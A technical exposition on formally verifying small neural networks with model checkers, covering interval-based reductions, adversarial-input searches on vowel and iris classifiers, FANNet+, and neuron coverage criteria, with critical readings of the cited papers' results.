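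Sena and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this on the Boolean-input network. The neuron a has the potential a₁ = 2x₁ − 3y₁, which is negative if y₁ = 1 and non-negative if y₁ = 0, so its ReLU has to stay. A solver might learn the lemma that y₁ = 1 makes a₁ negative, whatever x₁ is.

The potentials b₁ = x₁ + 4y₁ and f₁ = 3x₁ + y₁ contain no negative terms, so the conditions b₁ < 0 and f₁ < 0 are unsatisfiable. The three lines

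a₂ = (a₁ < 0 ? 0 : a₁)
b₂ = (b₁ < 0 ? 0 : b₁)
f₂ = (f₁ < 0 ? 0 : f₁)

therefore become

a₂ = (a₁ < 0 ? 0 : a₁)
b₂ = b₁
f₂ = f₁

and two of the three ReLUs disappear. The potentials range from −3 to 2, from 0 to 5 and from 0 to 4. These ranges already prove the original assertion that a ≤ 2, b ≤ 5 and f ≤ 4, so no search is necessary. With the stricter assertion a ≤ 1, the solver would still have to look for a violation.

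Interval analysis finds the same ranges in this network without calling the solver. Solver checks are slower but can decide more neurons because they use the equations as well as the limits. Suppose the two-pixel network had another neuron with potential y[0] − y[1] − 0.02. The intervals above would place this potential between −0.02 and 0.38, which leaves the neuron undecided. A solver check would show that the potential is always at least about 0.02, so the neuron is always on.

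### Which reductions mattered

Sena and colleagues tested the reductions in an ablation study, which changes one setting at a time. They checked the 27 iris and 25 vowel properties at 8, 16 and 32 bits, for 156 checks in total. The standard setup used the Yices solver, with constant propagation (their switch for constant folding), slicing and expression simplification turned on and incremental solving turned off. They set no time limit, but the server had 128 GB of memory. The paper plots the individual times, so the effects on speed are approximate.

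| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Turn off expression simplification | Every check ran out of memory |
| Add intervals from Frama-C | Up to 100 times faster for safe properties, but no clear gain when a counterexample exists |
| Add ESBMC's own intervals | Almost none |
| Turn off slicing | Slightly slower, mainly in short checks |
| Turn off constant propagation | None |
| Turn on incremental solving | No improvement |
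| Replace Yices with Boolector | Slower in most checks, in some by a factor of 100 |
| Balance the sums in the source code | Very little, but one additional check ran out of memory |

Constant propagation did not help because every input could vary, but it might help with attacks that change only a few pixels. Incremental solving probably did not help because the extra solver calls took more time than they saved. Sena and colleagues suggest it could be more useful for checking many properties of the same network, where the solver could reuse its lemmas.

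The evidence on balancing is unclear. The paper calls it crucial and cites the experiment with expression simplification, but the researchers switched off many rules at once in that experiment. When they balanced the source code by hand, the times barely changed. They attribute this to ESBMC reordering the sums anyway, so that the solver receives both versions in much the same form. If so, neither experiment measures the effect of balancing alone.

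The size of the activation tables mattered much more. Moving from two decimal places to three, which makes a table ten times finer, caused 66 of the 156 checks to run out of memory, including all 62 that had previously found a counterexample. Moving from one decimal place to two changed only one verdict, from unsafe to safe.

Both networks are tiny, and neither contains a ReLU (the iris network uses tanh and the vowel network uses the sigmoid), so the study does not measure the benefit of deciding ReLUs in advance. Henzinger and colleagues provide better evidence for that. They checked a six-bit digit classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons on 391 images.

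| Setup | Images solved |
|---|---|
| All reductions | 318 |
| Without sharing multiplications | 316 |
| Without shortened bit-vectors | 315 |
| Without interval analysis | 107 |
| Without ReLU simplification | 88 |

Simplifying the ReLUs accounts for most of the gain. Removing interval analysis hurt performance less than removing the ReLU simplification, which is odd because the simplification depends on the intervals. The shortened bit-vectors also depend on the intervals, and the paper suggests that these bit-vectors create extra links between variables, which hinder the solver's quick initial search. Removing interval analysis would remove those links too, which might explain the difference.

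Intervals don't always help. In their 2020 search for adversarial vowel images, Sena and colleagues ran 21 checks with and without ESBMC's own intervals. Seventeen finished both ways, and their times differed by less than 1%. One finished only with intervals and another only without them. The same analysis did make their coverage checks faster. According to the 2021 paper, ESBMC's intervals work only for integer variables, which would explain the lack of improvement, but according to the 2020 paper, they also cover floating-point variables.

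### When an assumption removes real cases

An interval that is too wide only makes the solver's work harder. One that is too narrow discards real runs and can turn an unsafe network into a "safe" one. The faulty assumption in the 2020 paper's sigmoid routine is an example:

```
if index >= 4000:
    assume(index >= 4001)
    output = 1
```

The assumption should be `index >= 4000`. The index is 100u + 2,000, so the excluded value of 4,000 corresponds to an activation potential of 20.

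Suppose a neuron has one black-and-white pixel x as its input, a weight of 20 and no bias. The program asserts that the neuron's output is at most 0.9.

| x | Index | Output | Assertion holds? | Effect of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.5 | Yes | Run kept |
| 1 | 4,000 | 1 | No | Run discarded |

The faulty assumption excludes the violation at x = 1, which the checker would otherwise find. The only remaining run satisfies the assertion, so the checker reports success.

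A safe way to add an assumption is to check it as an assertion first. In this example, `assert(index >= 4001)` would fail for x = 1 and reveal the mistake. If the assertion holds in every run, turning it into an assumption cannot discard any of them. The extra check takes time, but it only has to cover the code up to the assertion.

A correct interval can also become wrong if the program changes afterward. According to Song and colleagues, QNNVerifier calculates intervals with Frama-C and only then replaces the arithmetic with fixed-point operations. The network in the earlier example outputs 2.745 in real arithmetic but 2.6875 with six fractional bits and truncation. An interval calculated before the replacement might require the output to be between 2.744 and 2.746. In the fixed-point program, this would exclude the only run, which violates the requirement f ≥ 2.7, so the verifier would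 miss the violation. The workflow in the 2021 paper by Sena and colleagues avoids this problem because the fixed-point operations are already in place when Frama-C calculates the intervals.

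## Searching for adversarial inputs and confirming them

Once the harness, the arithmetic and the reductions are set up, a single run of the model checker searches for an adversarial input. The best-documented searches use the vowel classifier, which labels 5×5-pixel images as A, E, I, O or U.

### One search from start to finish

In their 2021 paper, Sena and colleagues describe a search that starts from a clean image of an "A". The search limits the maximum norm of the change to 80 grey levels out of 255, so a black pixel can rise from 0 to 80 and a white one can fall from 255 to 175. It uses fixed-point numbers with 8 bits before the point and 8 after it. In this format, each of the 25 pixels has about 81 permitted values, so there are about 81²⁵, or 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible images.

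The harness has the form described earlier and asserts that "A" scores higher than every other letter. The solver finds the resulting formula satisfiable. The satisfying assignment contains 25 pixel values, which form an image that the encoded network does not classify as an "A".

An image found by the model checker is only a candidate adversarial input, because the encoded network uses a lookup table in place of the sigmoid. To confirm the images they found, Sena and colleagues ran them through a separate MATLAB version of the network with the ordinary sigmoid. Their 2019 and 2020 papers both report that this version misclassified every image.

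Besides the image's class, a replay should check that the image lies within γ of the original and that every pixel has a valid brightness. It should also check that the separate code classifies the original correctly, because otherwise a mistake in copying the weights could make any image look adversarial.

For example, the two-pixel harness with γ = 0.03 gives the counterexample (0.88, 0.128), which scores 1.376 for the correct class and 1.392 for the other. The pixels have moved by 0.02 and 0.028 from the original (0.9, 0.1), so the image is inside the region. Saving it as an ordinary image file rounds the pixels to grey levels 224 and 33, or about 0.878 and 0.129. The scores become 1.369 and 1.396, so the network still chooses the wrong class, and the second pixel is still just within its limit.

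MATLAB normally calculates in 64-bit floating point, so a replay there can wrongly reject an image that is adversarial only for a device's fixed-point code. Replaying each image in both the deployed code and high precision is therefore safer. The images that Sena and colleagues found all fooled the MATLAB version, so none of them depended on fixed-point rounding. A tool that uses real arithmetic could in principle have found them too.

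### The searches of 2019 and 2020

In 2019, Sena and colleagues ran 14 searches, each with a limit on the Euclidean distance from a base letter.

| Base letter | γ | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 1, 4, 8, 6 |
| E | 0.5, 0.7, 1.5, 3.0 | 25, 25, 14, 12 |
| U | 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 6, 5, 20, 19 |
| A | 1.0, 1.5 | 63, 63 |

The average was about 19 hours. The abstract gives the number of adversarial cases as 28, twice the number of runs (14), and the paper does not explain the difference. A run normally stops at its first counterexample, so 14 is the safer figure.

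The 2020 paper by Sena and colleagues describes 21 searches, each run with and without ESBMC's interval analysis, which made little difference to the times. Eighteen searches finished with the analysis, 18 finished without it, and 19 finished in at least one of the two runs. This explains why the paper reports both a success rate of 85.8% (18 of 21 searches) and 19 adversarial cases.

The two searches that finished in only one setup took less than ten hours there. Others ran for days and still finished, so a simple time limit probably doesn't explain why these two failed in the other setup.

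The 19 successful searches took about 47 hours on average. The paper's introduction gives a median of around 46 hours, but the median of the times in its table is about 30 hours. (One column of the table is headed "h", but its times must also be in minutes, because they almost exactly match the times in minutes for the same searches.) All 19 found an adversarial input, so these experiments did not prove that the network is robust around any letter.

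The test file names seem to give the base letter and the wrong letter. For example, "iao10" matches a picture of an "A" that the network misclassifies as an "O", with γ = 1.0. Grouping the times by these letters shows an odd pattern. The table gives the times in hours, with γ in brackets.

| Search | γ below 1 | γ from 1 to 1.5 | γ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A taken for E | 77.5 (0.3), 77.5 (0.5) | 90.5 (1.0), 90.5 (1.5) | – |
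| A taken for O | Unfinished (0.3 and 0.5) | 126.6 (1.0), 126.1 (1.5) | – |
| E taken for O | 82.5 (0.5), 82.6 (0.7) | 38.1 (1.5) | 30.3 |
| E taken for U | – | – | 12.1 |
| O taken for U | 4.3 (0.5), 4.3 (0.7) | 9.5 (1.5) | 15.9 |
| U taken for O | 6.7 (0.3), 6.7 (0.5) | 12.4 (1.0), 12.4 (1.5) | – |

Within each group, the times differ by less than 1%, even when one limit is much larger than the other. The times can more than double from one group to another. The 2019 times follow the same pattern, though they are rounded to whole hours.

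Times this close suggest that the solver received practically the same formula. That would happen if the program rounded the distance down to a whole number before comparing it with γ. Limits of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 would then all admit any image less than 1 away from the original, and limits of 1.0 and 1.5 would admit any image less than 2 away. This is only a guess, since the tables do not list the distances of the images found, which would settle it. The possibility is a good reason to recompute the distance in every replay.

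### Faster searches in 2021

The 52 test cases in the 2021 paper are the 25 vowel and 27 iris regions used in the ablation study, not adversarial inputs. At 8, 16 and 32 bits, Sena and colleagues obtained these verdicts:

| Network | Checks | Proved safe | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 81 | 72 | 9 |
| Vowels | 75 | 22 | 53 |

Most runs took minutes, on the same model of processor and with the same amount of memory as in 2020. In the ablation study, the speed-up came from the Yices solver, expression simplification and, for safe regions only, Frama-C's intervals. But the searches also changed from CUDA to plain C, from 64-bit words to words of at most 32 bits, and from the Euclidean norm to the maximum norm. No experiment separates the effects of these changes, so it's unclear how much of the speed-up comes from better tools and how much from an easier problem.

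Faster runs allowed tests of five region sizes for each letter (10, 20, 40, 80 and 120 grey levels). The verdicts for 16 and 32 bits are identical, and they bracket the size at which each letter stops being robust.

| Letter | Largest size proved safe | Smallest size with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| E | 20 | 40 |
| I | None | 10 |
| O | 10 | 20 |
| U | 20 | 40 |

The paper defines the size as the full width of the region, which would let a pixel's brightness rise or fall by only half that amount. However, its worked example allows a change of 80 levels in each direction. Even if the size is the limit in each direction, the network misclassifies an "I" when no pixel has changed by more than 10 levels, or 4% of the brightness range.

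### Are the finds adversarial?

A satisfying assignment shows that the network changed its answer, but not that the new answer is wrong. In the slides for their 2019 talk, Sena and colleagues call a case adversarial, rather than a simple error, only if humans can easily recognize the correct label. The "I" surely passes this test, but some of the other inputs found may not.

The distance between the clean "A" and "O" is √6 ≈ 2.449, as expected for two black-and-white images that differ in six pixels. The 2019 searches around the "O" with γ = 2.5 and 3.5 therefore included the clean "A", which the harness counts as a misclassified "O". These two runs took 14 hours in total and could not have provided any evidence about robustness.

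The paper lists these runs under "O", but the slides show the same values of γ under the caption "E" misclassified as "O", so the records are not entirely clear. The papers don't give the distance between those two letters. Still, γ = 3.5 lets 12 of the 25 pixels switch completely between black and white (√12 ≈ 3.46), which is enough to turn many letters into something else.

The 2020 search around the "O" with γ = 2.5 has a similar problem. If its file name means that it looked for an image that the network takes for a "U", the clean "A" would not count. But on a 5×5 grid, removing three pixels from the top of an "O" can produce a "U", only √3 ≈ 1.73 away. (The file name ends in 30, so the limit may have been 3.0, which would make the region larger still.)

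Running the image in MATLAB cannot reveal this mistake, because the network gives the same reasonable answer there. Someone has to look at the image, or at least compare how far it is from the clean letter of each class.

The iris results should be interpreted with similar care. With 16 and 32 bits, the network fails only in the largest regions, which cover half the range of every measurement. *Iris versicolor* and *Iris virginica* overlap in their measurements, so a region that large around one species may contain real flowers of the other.

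### Choosing γ

A useful upper limit on γ is half the distance between the closest clean images of different classes. Suppose two such images are D apart and γ is less than D/2. By the triangle inequality, any image within γ of the first is more than D/2 from the second, so it is closer to the first. For "A" and "O", this gives a limit of about 1.22. With γ = 1.5, the solver could move all six differing pixels 61% of the way from "O" to "A", producing an image closer to the "A".

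Keeping changes below half the distance between two different letters excludes the worst cases but doesn't guarantee that the altered image is readable. Under the maximum norm, any two different clean black-and-white letters differ by 255 levels in at least one pixel, so half the distance is 127.5 levels. A limit of 120 meets this condition, but it allows black pixels to rise to 120 and white ones to fall to 135, which leaves an almost uniform grey square. With a limit of 80, every originally white pixel stays at least 95 levels brighter than every originally black one, so the letter remains visible.

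It helps to look at the most extreme images in the region before starting a search. If the concern is a particular disturbance, such as sensor noise, its measured size is a better guide to how large the region should be than a round number.

A counterexample at distance d also settles the verdict for every limit γ of d or more, and a proof that none exists within one limit covers all smaller limits. If the one-hour search around the "O" in 2019 really found an image within 0.5, the three searches with larger limits, which took 18 hours, could not change the verdict.

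A better plan is to narrow the gap between the largest limit proved safe and the smallest distance at which a counterexample is known. For the letter "A", the gap runs from 10 to 20 grey levels. The next search would use a limit of 15, and at most four searches would be needed to find the first whole grey level at which the network fails.

### Measuring how much noise a network tolerates

*Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) describes an automated search that starts with a large noise limit and reduces it until the network classifies the input correctly under all permitted noise, or until time runs out. The search checks a model of the network written for nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, rather than the network's code.

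Their earlier framework, *FANNet* (2019), also used nuXmv, partly because the number of states can grow exponentially with noise. But its model had a separate state for each combination of noise values and each class. One of the networks predicts heart disease and receives noise on four inputs. Noise of up to 10% in either direction, in whole percentages, gives 21 values per input. With two classes and an initial state, the model therefore has

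2 × 21⁴ + 1 = 388,963 states.

The new version, FANNet+, treats the noise as an unknown and needs only three states: the initial state and one for each class. The average time per check fell from more than 24 hours to 15 seconds. For a smaller network that distinguishes two types of leukemia, the time fell from about 2.4 hours to less than a second, a speedup of up to 8,000 times.

The solver still has to rule out every noise combination, but it can now exclude many at once instead of visiting a state for each. A C harness with nondeterministic inputs already works this way, so the 8,000-fold gain is over the group's earlier model, not over checking code.

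Faster checks also produce more counterexamples, which can reveal patterns. In five minutes on the heart-disease network, FANNet found at most 117 counterexamples, while FANNet+ found up to 2,181. About 70% of the leukemia training data belongs to one leukemia type, and noise rarely made the network mistake that type for the other. Naseer and colleagues see this as a sign of bias from the unbalanced data.

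In FANNet's smaller collection of counterexamples, positive noise on one gene measurement never appeared, so the network seemed insensitive to it. FANNet+ found a few misclassifications with such noise. A pattern in a collection of counterexamples can suggest that an input has no effect, but only a separate check can prove it.

For larger networks, Naseer and colleagues divide the problem by random input segmentation. They cut the range of each input into segments, leave some inputs free and fix each of the others at a random value from one of its segments. With five inputs, ten segments each and one free input at a time, this would produce 5 × 10⁴ = 50,000 small problems, which can be solved in parallel.

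Each of these problems covers only a line through a five-dimensional region, and even 50,000 lines leave almost all of the region unsearched. The method can therefore find violations but cannot prove that there are none, so the paper reports "no counterexample found" instead of "safe". If every input could vary over its whole segment, the segments would cover the region, and unsatisfiable results for all of them would prove that it contains no violations.

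FANNet+ was tested on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. These have roughly 80 times as many parameters as the networks FANNet could handle. For one safety property, FANNet+ found violations in 34 networks and timed out on the other 11. For another, it timed out on all 45.

In one case, FANNet+ reported a violation where two network verifiers, Reluplex and Marabou, had found the network safe. Naseer and colleagues confirmed the violation with Marabou's Python interface and concluded that FANNet+ was right. But the property, as usually defined, applies only if the other aircraft's bearing is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and the reported input has a bearing of 3. The paper does not state the unit. If it is degrees, the bearing is about 0.052 radians and within the limit, but if it is radians, the other aircraft is almost directly behind. The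 disagreement could therefore come from an input outside the permitted region rather than an error in the two verifiers.

### What to do after each outcome

If the checker reports a counterexample, the first step is to replay it, recompute its distance and look at it. If it passes these checks, the next search can use a distance limit just below that of the counterexample. Sena and colleagues also planned to add such images to the training data. But retraining changes the weights, so earlier proofs no longer apply and have to be repeated.

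If a counterexample fails the replay, the region may still contain a real adversarial input, because the solver stopped at the first image it found. The failure usually comes from the lookup table, a difference in arithmetic or a mistake in the harness. After fixing the cause, the user should run the search again. Excluding the false image with an extra assumption is quicker, but a later proof will not cover any inputs the assumption removed.

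If the checker reports success, it should report failure when the assertion is replaced with one that is always false, and also when the original assertion is checked with a large enough γ. If both tests fail as expected, the proof covers every image in the region around that base image, but none outside it. Moving a letter sideways by one pixel can switch many pixels from black to white, so a proof for the centered "A" at size 10 does not cover a shifted "A".

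A search that times out leaves open whether an adversarial input exists. In 2020, the searches for an "A" that the network classifies as an "O" timed out with γ = 0.3 and 0.5. The searches for an "A" classified as an "E" found images under the same limits, so the network is not robust around the "A", assuming the program enforced the limits correctly. If none of the searches had found an image, the timeouts would have left the network's robustness around the "A" undecided.

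An ordinary attack such as PGD is worth running before spending more days on the solver, since a single confirmed adversarial input shows that the region is unsafe. If the attack finds nothing, the solver may still be able to prove safety for a smaller γ. The region can also be split into parts, with every pixel still free to vary within each part. Halving the ranges of ten pixels gives 1,024 smaller problems, and the whole region is safe if all of them are unsatisfiable. Shorter words or a coarser lookup table can also help the solver finish, but they change the program, so the result applies directly to the deployed network only if it uses them too.

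## Checking covering methods and judging what they show

The searches described so far assert that the network keeps the correct class. Sena and colleagues also gave ESBMC an assertion that a set of test images exercises at least a certain share of the neurons. The rules for when a neuron counts as exercised come from aircraft software testing.

### The avionics criterion

Software testers use coverage to measure how much of a program their tests run. The simplest version, statement coverage, is the share of statements that at least one test runs. Low coverage shows that the tests have skipped part of the program, but a program can still have bugs when coverage is high.

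DO-178C, the main standard for certifying airborne software, requires a stricter criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision is a true/false result that the program acts on, and its conditions are the comparisons that it combines. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018) give this example in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*:

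d = ((a > 3) ∨ (b = 0)) ∧ (c ≠ 4)

Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, are enough to make every condition and the decision take both values. But a program that left out b = 0 altogether would pass both of them. MC/DC needs four tests:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | False | True | False |
| 2 | True | False | True | True |
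| 3 | False | True | True | True |
| 4 | False | True | False | False |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether a > 3, tests 1 and 3 only in whether b = 0, and tests 3 and 4 only in whether c ≠ 4. The decision changes within each pair. The program without b = 0 would now fail test 3.

Testers learn almost nothing about a neural network from criteria like statement coverage, because a single image runs nearly every line of its code. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) describe a more basic difference from ordinary programs, which is that a network's rules come from training on data rather than from engineers, so a specification would have to cover the data and the training too. They found no method for certifying such software at the time.

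### From conditions to neurons

Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. Neurons in later layers are thought to represent more complex features, so according to *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the tests should show whether each feature appears and how simpler features affect a more complex one.

A neuron isn't simply true or false like a condition in a program, so the criteria must define when it changes. They use three definitions, each comparing a pair of inputs.

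- **Sign change:** the neuron's activation potential is negative for one input and zero or positive for the other. For a ReLU neuron, this means switching on or off.
- **Value change:** the potential keeps its sign but changes by a significant amount. Sena and colleagues divide the first potential by the second and require the ratio to be at least some number d.
- **Distance change:** no neuron in the layer changes sign, but the layer's potentials, taken together as a vector, pass a distance test.

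Sun and colleagues require the distance to be small, because two unrelated images could easily differ in many ways. The 2019 paper by Sena and colleagues instead requires the distance to be at least d. Their 2020 paper returns to an upper limit.

The four covering methods combine a change in one layer with a change in the next.

| Method | In the earlier layer | In the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| SS-Cover (sign-sign) | Exactly one neuron changes sign | A neuron changes sign |
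| SV-Cover (sign-value) | Exactly one neuron changes sign | A neuron's value changes |
| DS-Cover (distance-sign) | The layer has a distance change | A neuron changes sign |
| DV-Cover (distance-value) | The layer has a distance change | A neuron's value changes |

The requirement that exactly one neuron in the layer change sign corresponds to MC/DC's requirement that a condition change the decision by itself. The analogy is loose because the other neurons' values can still change, even though their signs don't, and these changes may be what flips the sign of the neuron in the next layer.

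Sun and colleagues later replaced the two distance methods with versions in which a single neuron's value changes (VS and VV), and let a group of neurons take the place of one, in the journal paper *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang et al., 2019). Sena and colleagues use the original four methods.

### The four methods on six neurons

The 2020 paper illustrates the methods on a network with two inputs and layers of three, two and one neurons. In its notation, n₃₁ is the third neuron of layer 1, whereas Sun and colleagues put the layer number first and the 2019 paper uses both orders. The table gives the activation potentials for four inputs.

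| Neuron | Ex1: (1, −3) | Ex2: (1, −1) | Ex3: (1, −1.2) | Ex4: (1, −7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n₁₁ | −1.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −3.3 |
| n₂₁ | −1.80 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −4.60 |
| n₃₁ | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −1.70 |
| n₁₂ | −0.79 | 0.51 | 0.38 | −3.39 |
| n₂₂ | −1.370 | 0.090 | −0.056 | −4.290 |
| n₁₃ | −1.417 | 0.353 | 0.176 | −4.957 |

The first entry, for example, is 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) − 0.2 = −1.3.

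**SS-Cover.** Between Ex1 and Ex2, n₃₁ is the only neuron in layer 1 that changes sign, and both neurons in layer 2 change sign. The two inputs therefore SS-cover the pairs (n₃₁, n₁₂) and (n₃₁, n₂₂). The output n₁₃ also changes sign, but this covers no further pair because both neurons in layer 2 changed, so the output's change can't be attributed to either one alone.

Between Ex2 and Ex3, no neuron in layer 1 changes sign, but n₂₂ drops from 0.090 to −0.056. This counts towards DS-Cover only if the distance moved by the potentials in layer 1 is within an upper limit. They move by 0.10, 0.14 and 0.06, a Euclidean distance of about 0.18. The paper's experiments use a limit of 0.1, so the example needs a looser one.

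**SV-Cover.** With the same two inputs, only n₂₂ changes sign in layer 2. The output stays positive but falls from 0.353 to 0.176, a ratio of just over 2, so the inputs SV-cover (n₂₂, n₁₃) if d is 2 or less.

**DV-Cover.** No neuron changes sign between Ex4 and Ex1. With Ex4 first, the ratios for n₁₂, n₂₂ and n₁₃ are about 4.3, 3.1 and 3.5, which count as value changes for any d up to 3. But the distance in layer 1 is about 3.6, so this example works only with a very high upper limit on that distance.

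In the table, n₁₃ falls by exactly 0.885 each time x₂ falls by 1, whatever the value of x₂. The paper describes a network with sigmoids between its layers, which would not respond linearly, so the table seems to leave the sigmoids out. The definitions work the same way on these numbers, but the real network would have different potentials from layer 2 onward.

### Coverage as an assertion

To check coverage with ESBMC, the program computes the potentials for each image, counts the neurons that a covering method covers, and asserts

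covered neurons / all neurons ≥ P.

Sena and colleagues set P to 80%. They illustrate the count with a clean "U" and a noisy "U" from the vowel classifier. The table lists each layer's potentials in order, rounded to two decimal places.

| Layer | "U" | Noisy "U" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.89, 8.78, 2.96, 10.42, 8.17 | 4.62, 9.80, 5.74, 4.05, 14.47 |
| 2 | −3.86, 5.33, −3.77, 0.57 | −9.31, 5.26, −5.71, −2.03 |
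| 3 | −6.71, −15.82, −10.06, −9.69, −0.56 | −7.15, −17.25, −13.07, −4.87, 3.36 |

One neuron changes sign in each layer: the first in layer 1, the fourth in layer 2 and the fifth in layer 3. The images therefore SS-cover two pairs, which link these three neurons in a chain. The three neurons are 21% of the 14, so the assertion fails.

The coverage percentage depends heavily on what one counts. The formula in the paper adds up covered pairs, which would give 2/14, or 14%, but the worked example counts the neurons in those pairs. Sun and colleagues divide covered pairs by all possible pairs. Layers of five, four and five neurons have 20 + 20 = 40 pairs between them, so their measure gives 2/40, or 5%. Percentages from the two groups are therefore not comparable.

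The network gives the same answer for both images in this pair, because the fifth output is the highest for each. The noise raises that output's score from 0.36 to 0.97 after the sigmoid. This contradicts the paper, which says that covering methods "measure how adversarial two images are" and describes SS-Cover as the clearest sign.

### Why one pair cannot reach 80%

No pair of images could have passed this assertion. SS-Cover counts a link between two layers only if exactly one neuron in the earlier layer changes sign. That leaves three ways for a pair of images to cover as many neurons as possible:

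| Sign changes in layers 1, 2 and 3 | Covered neurons |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, any number | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 2 or more, 1, 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 1, 1, 5 | 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 |

At most 7 of the 14 neurons (50%) can be covered, but 80% coverage requires at least 12. A failed assertion is therefore not evidence about these two particular images.

The 2020 paper describes a network with 25 inputs and layers of 10, 4 and 5 neurons, 19 neurons in all, but the table shows only 14 because it includes just five from the first layer. With all ten included, the maximum would still be seven neurons, but that would be 37% of the total. If any of the five missing neurons also changed sign between the two images, the pair that starts in layer 1 would no longer count.

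SV-Cover has a different weakness in these experiments. Sena and colleagues set d = 1, so a potential that doesn't change at all has a ratio of 1 and counts as a value change. With the clean "U" first, the second neuron of layer 2 changes by about 1% and passes, with a ratio of 5.33/5.26, or about 1.01. The first neuron of the same layer changes by 140%, from −3.86 to −9.31, but fails because its ratio is 0.41. Putting the noisy image first would reverse both results. Sun and colleagues give an example of a ratio test that accepts large changes in either direction, and in their own experiments they require a ratio of at least 2 or 5.

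### Two hundred training images

A set of images can cover more neurons than a single pair can, because different pairs can cover different neurons. Sena and colleagues checked all 200 images in the training set, of which 100 were noisy vowels and 100 were pictures of something else. None of the four covering methods reached 80% coverage.

| Method | Minutes without interval analysis | Minutes with it |
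|---|---|---|
| SS-Cover | 21 | 14 |
| DS-Cover | 20 | 14 |
| SV-Cover | 28 | 16 |
| DV-Cover | 30 | 16 |

The averages are about 25 and 15 minutes. ESBMC's interval analysis, which made little difference to the searches for adversarial images, made these checks 1.4 to 1.8 times faster. (The paper's introduction promises a speed-up of "one order of magnitude", which its own table does not support.)

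All of these images are fixed, so a solver has nothing to search for, and the check has the same outcome as running the program. With the layout in the text, 200 images need 200 × 310 = 62,000 multiplications by weights, and there are 19,900 pairs of images to compare. An ordinary computer does this in well under a second. The program could also print the actual coverage, whereas the assertion only shows that it is below 80%.

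The result shows that ESBMC and the operational models can process the network code correctly, at least on these inputs. But measuring coverage this way is much slower and less informative than using a short script.

### Letting the solver choose the second input

In their 2020 paper, Sena and colleagues also tried a version that does need a solver. They fixed one input and had the solver search a given range for a second one that raises the coverage to at least 50%. The assertion has to state that coverage stays below 50%, so that any input that violates it is one they want.

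They used the small ReLU network from the earlier examples,

f = ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y),

which has three neurons: two hidden ones, A and B, and the output f. With 1 for the fixed input and 2 for the solver's choice, the SS-Cover check might look like this:

```c
int sA = (A1 >= 0) != (A2 >= 0);   /* 1 if A changes sign */
int sB = (B1 >= 0) != (B2 >= 0);
int sf = (f1 >= 0) != (f2 >= 0);
int covered = (sA + sB == 1 && sf) ? 2 : 0;
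assert(2 * covered < 3);           /* fails at 50% or more */
```

ESBMC returned these verdicts, with times for the runs that used interval analysis:

| Method | Verdict | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| SS-Cover | Safe (no such input) | 0.7 |
| DS-Cover | Safe (no such input) | 26.0 |
| SV-Cover | Unsafe (input found) | 0.6 |
| DV-Cover | Safe (no such input) | 27.5 |

Two of the "safe" verdicts follow from the network's design. The output is the sum of two ReLUs, so it is never negative. SS-Cover and DS-Cover both require the output to change sign, so no input could cover it under either criterion.

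DV-Cover doesn't need a sign change, and f can easily change its value. When d = 1, the value doesn't even have to change. If f is positive, a second input identical to the first has a distance of 0 and a ratio of 1, which passes if the distance limit is an upper limit. The verdict probably comes from how neurons are counted. The paper defines DV-Cover for one neuron in the later layer, and f is the only candidate, so coverage can't exceed 1 of 3 neurons, or 33%. SV-Cover counts both neurons in a pair and can reach 67%.

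For SV-Cover, the paper names two inputs, (2, 2) and (4, 1.3125), but not the fixed input.

| Input | 2x − 3y | x + 4y | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | −2 | 10 | 10 |
| (4, 1.3125) | 4.0625 | 9.25 | 13.3125 |

The two inputs cannot both SV-cover f with the same fixed input. Because 2x − 3y has opposite signs for the two, any fixed input that differs from one of them in exactly one sign differs from the other in either no signs or both. The simplest reading is that the two inputs are themselves the covered pair, since A changes sign between them, B doesn't, and f rises by a third.

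Sena and colleagues conclude that inputs near (4, 1.3125) can probably produce an adversarial case. That doesn't follow from the experiment, because the network has a single output and no classes, so it cannot misclassify anything. The two inputs are also more than 2 apart.

The "safe" verdicts may be the more useful ones. Test generators can spend a long time on a goal that no input can meet, and such goals lower the reported coverage however good the tests are. If a solver proves a goal unreachable, testers can drop it from the count. Sena and colleagues don't present their method this way, and their three-neuron example doesn't show how well it would work on a larger network.

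### Does coverage lead to adversarial inputs?

The noisy "U" changes signs in every layer without changing the class. In the two-pixel harness, by contrast, the network misclassifies the counterexample (0.88, 0.128) even though both potentials and both pixels stay positive, as they were for the original image. SS-, SV- and DS-Cover all require a sign change, so this adversarial input covers nothing under any of these methods.

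Coverage could still be a useful guide if the tests needed to achieve it happen to include many adversarial inputs. Sun and colleagues tested this with a generator that starts from a correctly classified image and looks for a second image that covers a chosen pair of neurons. The generator keeps most neurons on or off as they were for the first image and flips only the chosen ones. This avoids case splits and makes the constraints linear, so a linear program can find the closest image that satisfies them. Each call took less than a second on average, but the generator misses any second image that would also require other neurons in those layers to switch.

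They trained ten networks on handwritten digits, each with at least 97% accuracy, and generated tests for the four later criteria.

| Criterion | Pairs covered | Test pairs that were adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| SS | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% |
| VS | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% |
| SV | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% |
| VV | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% |

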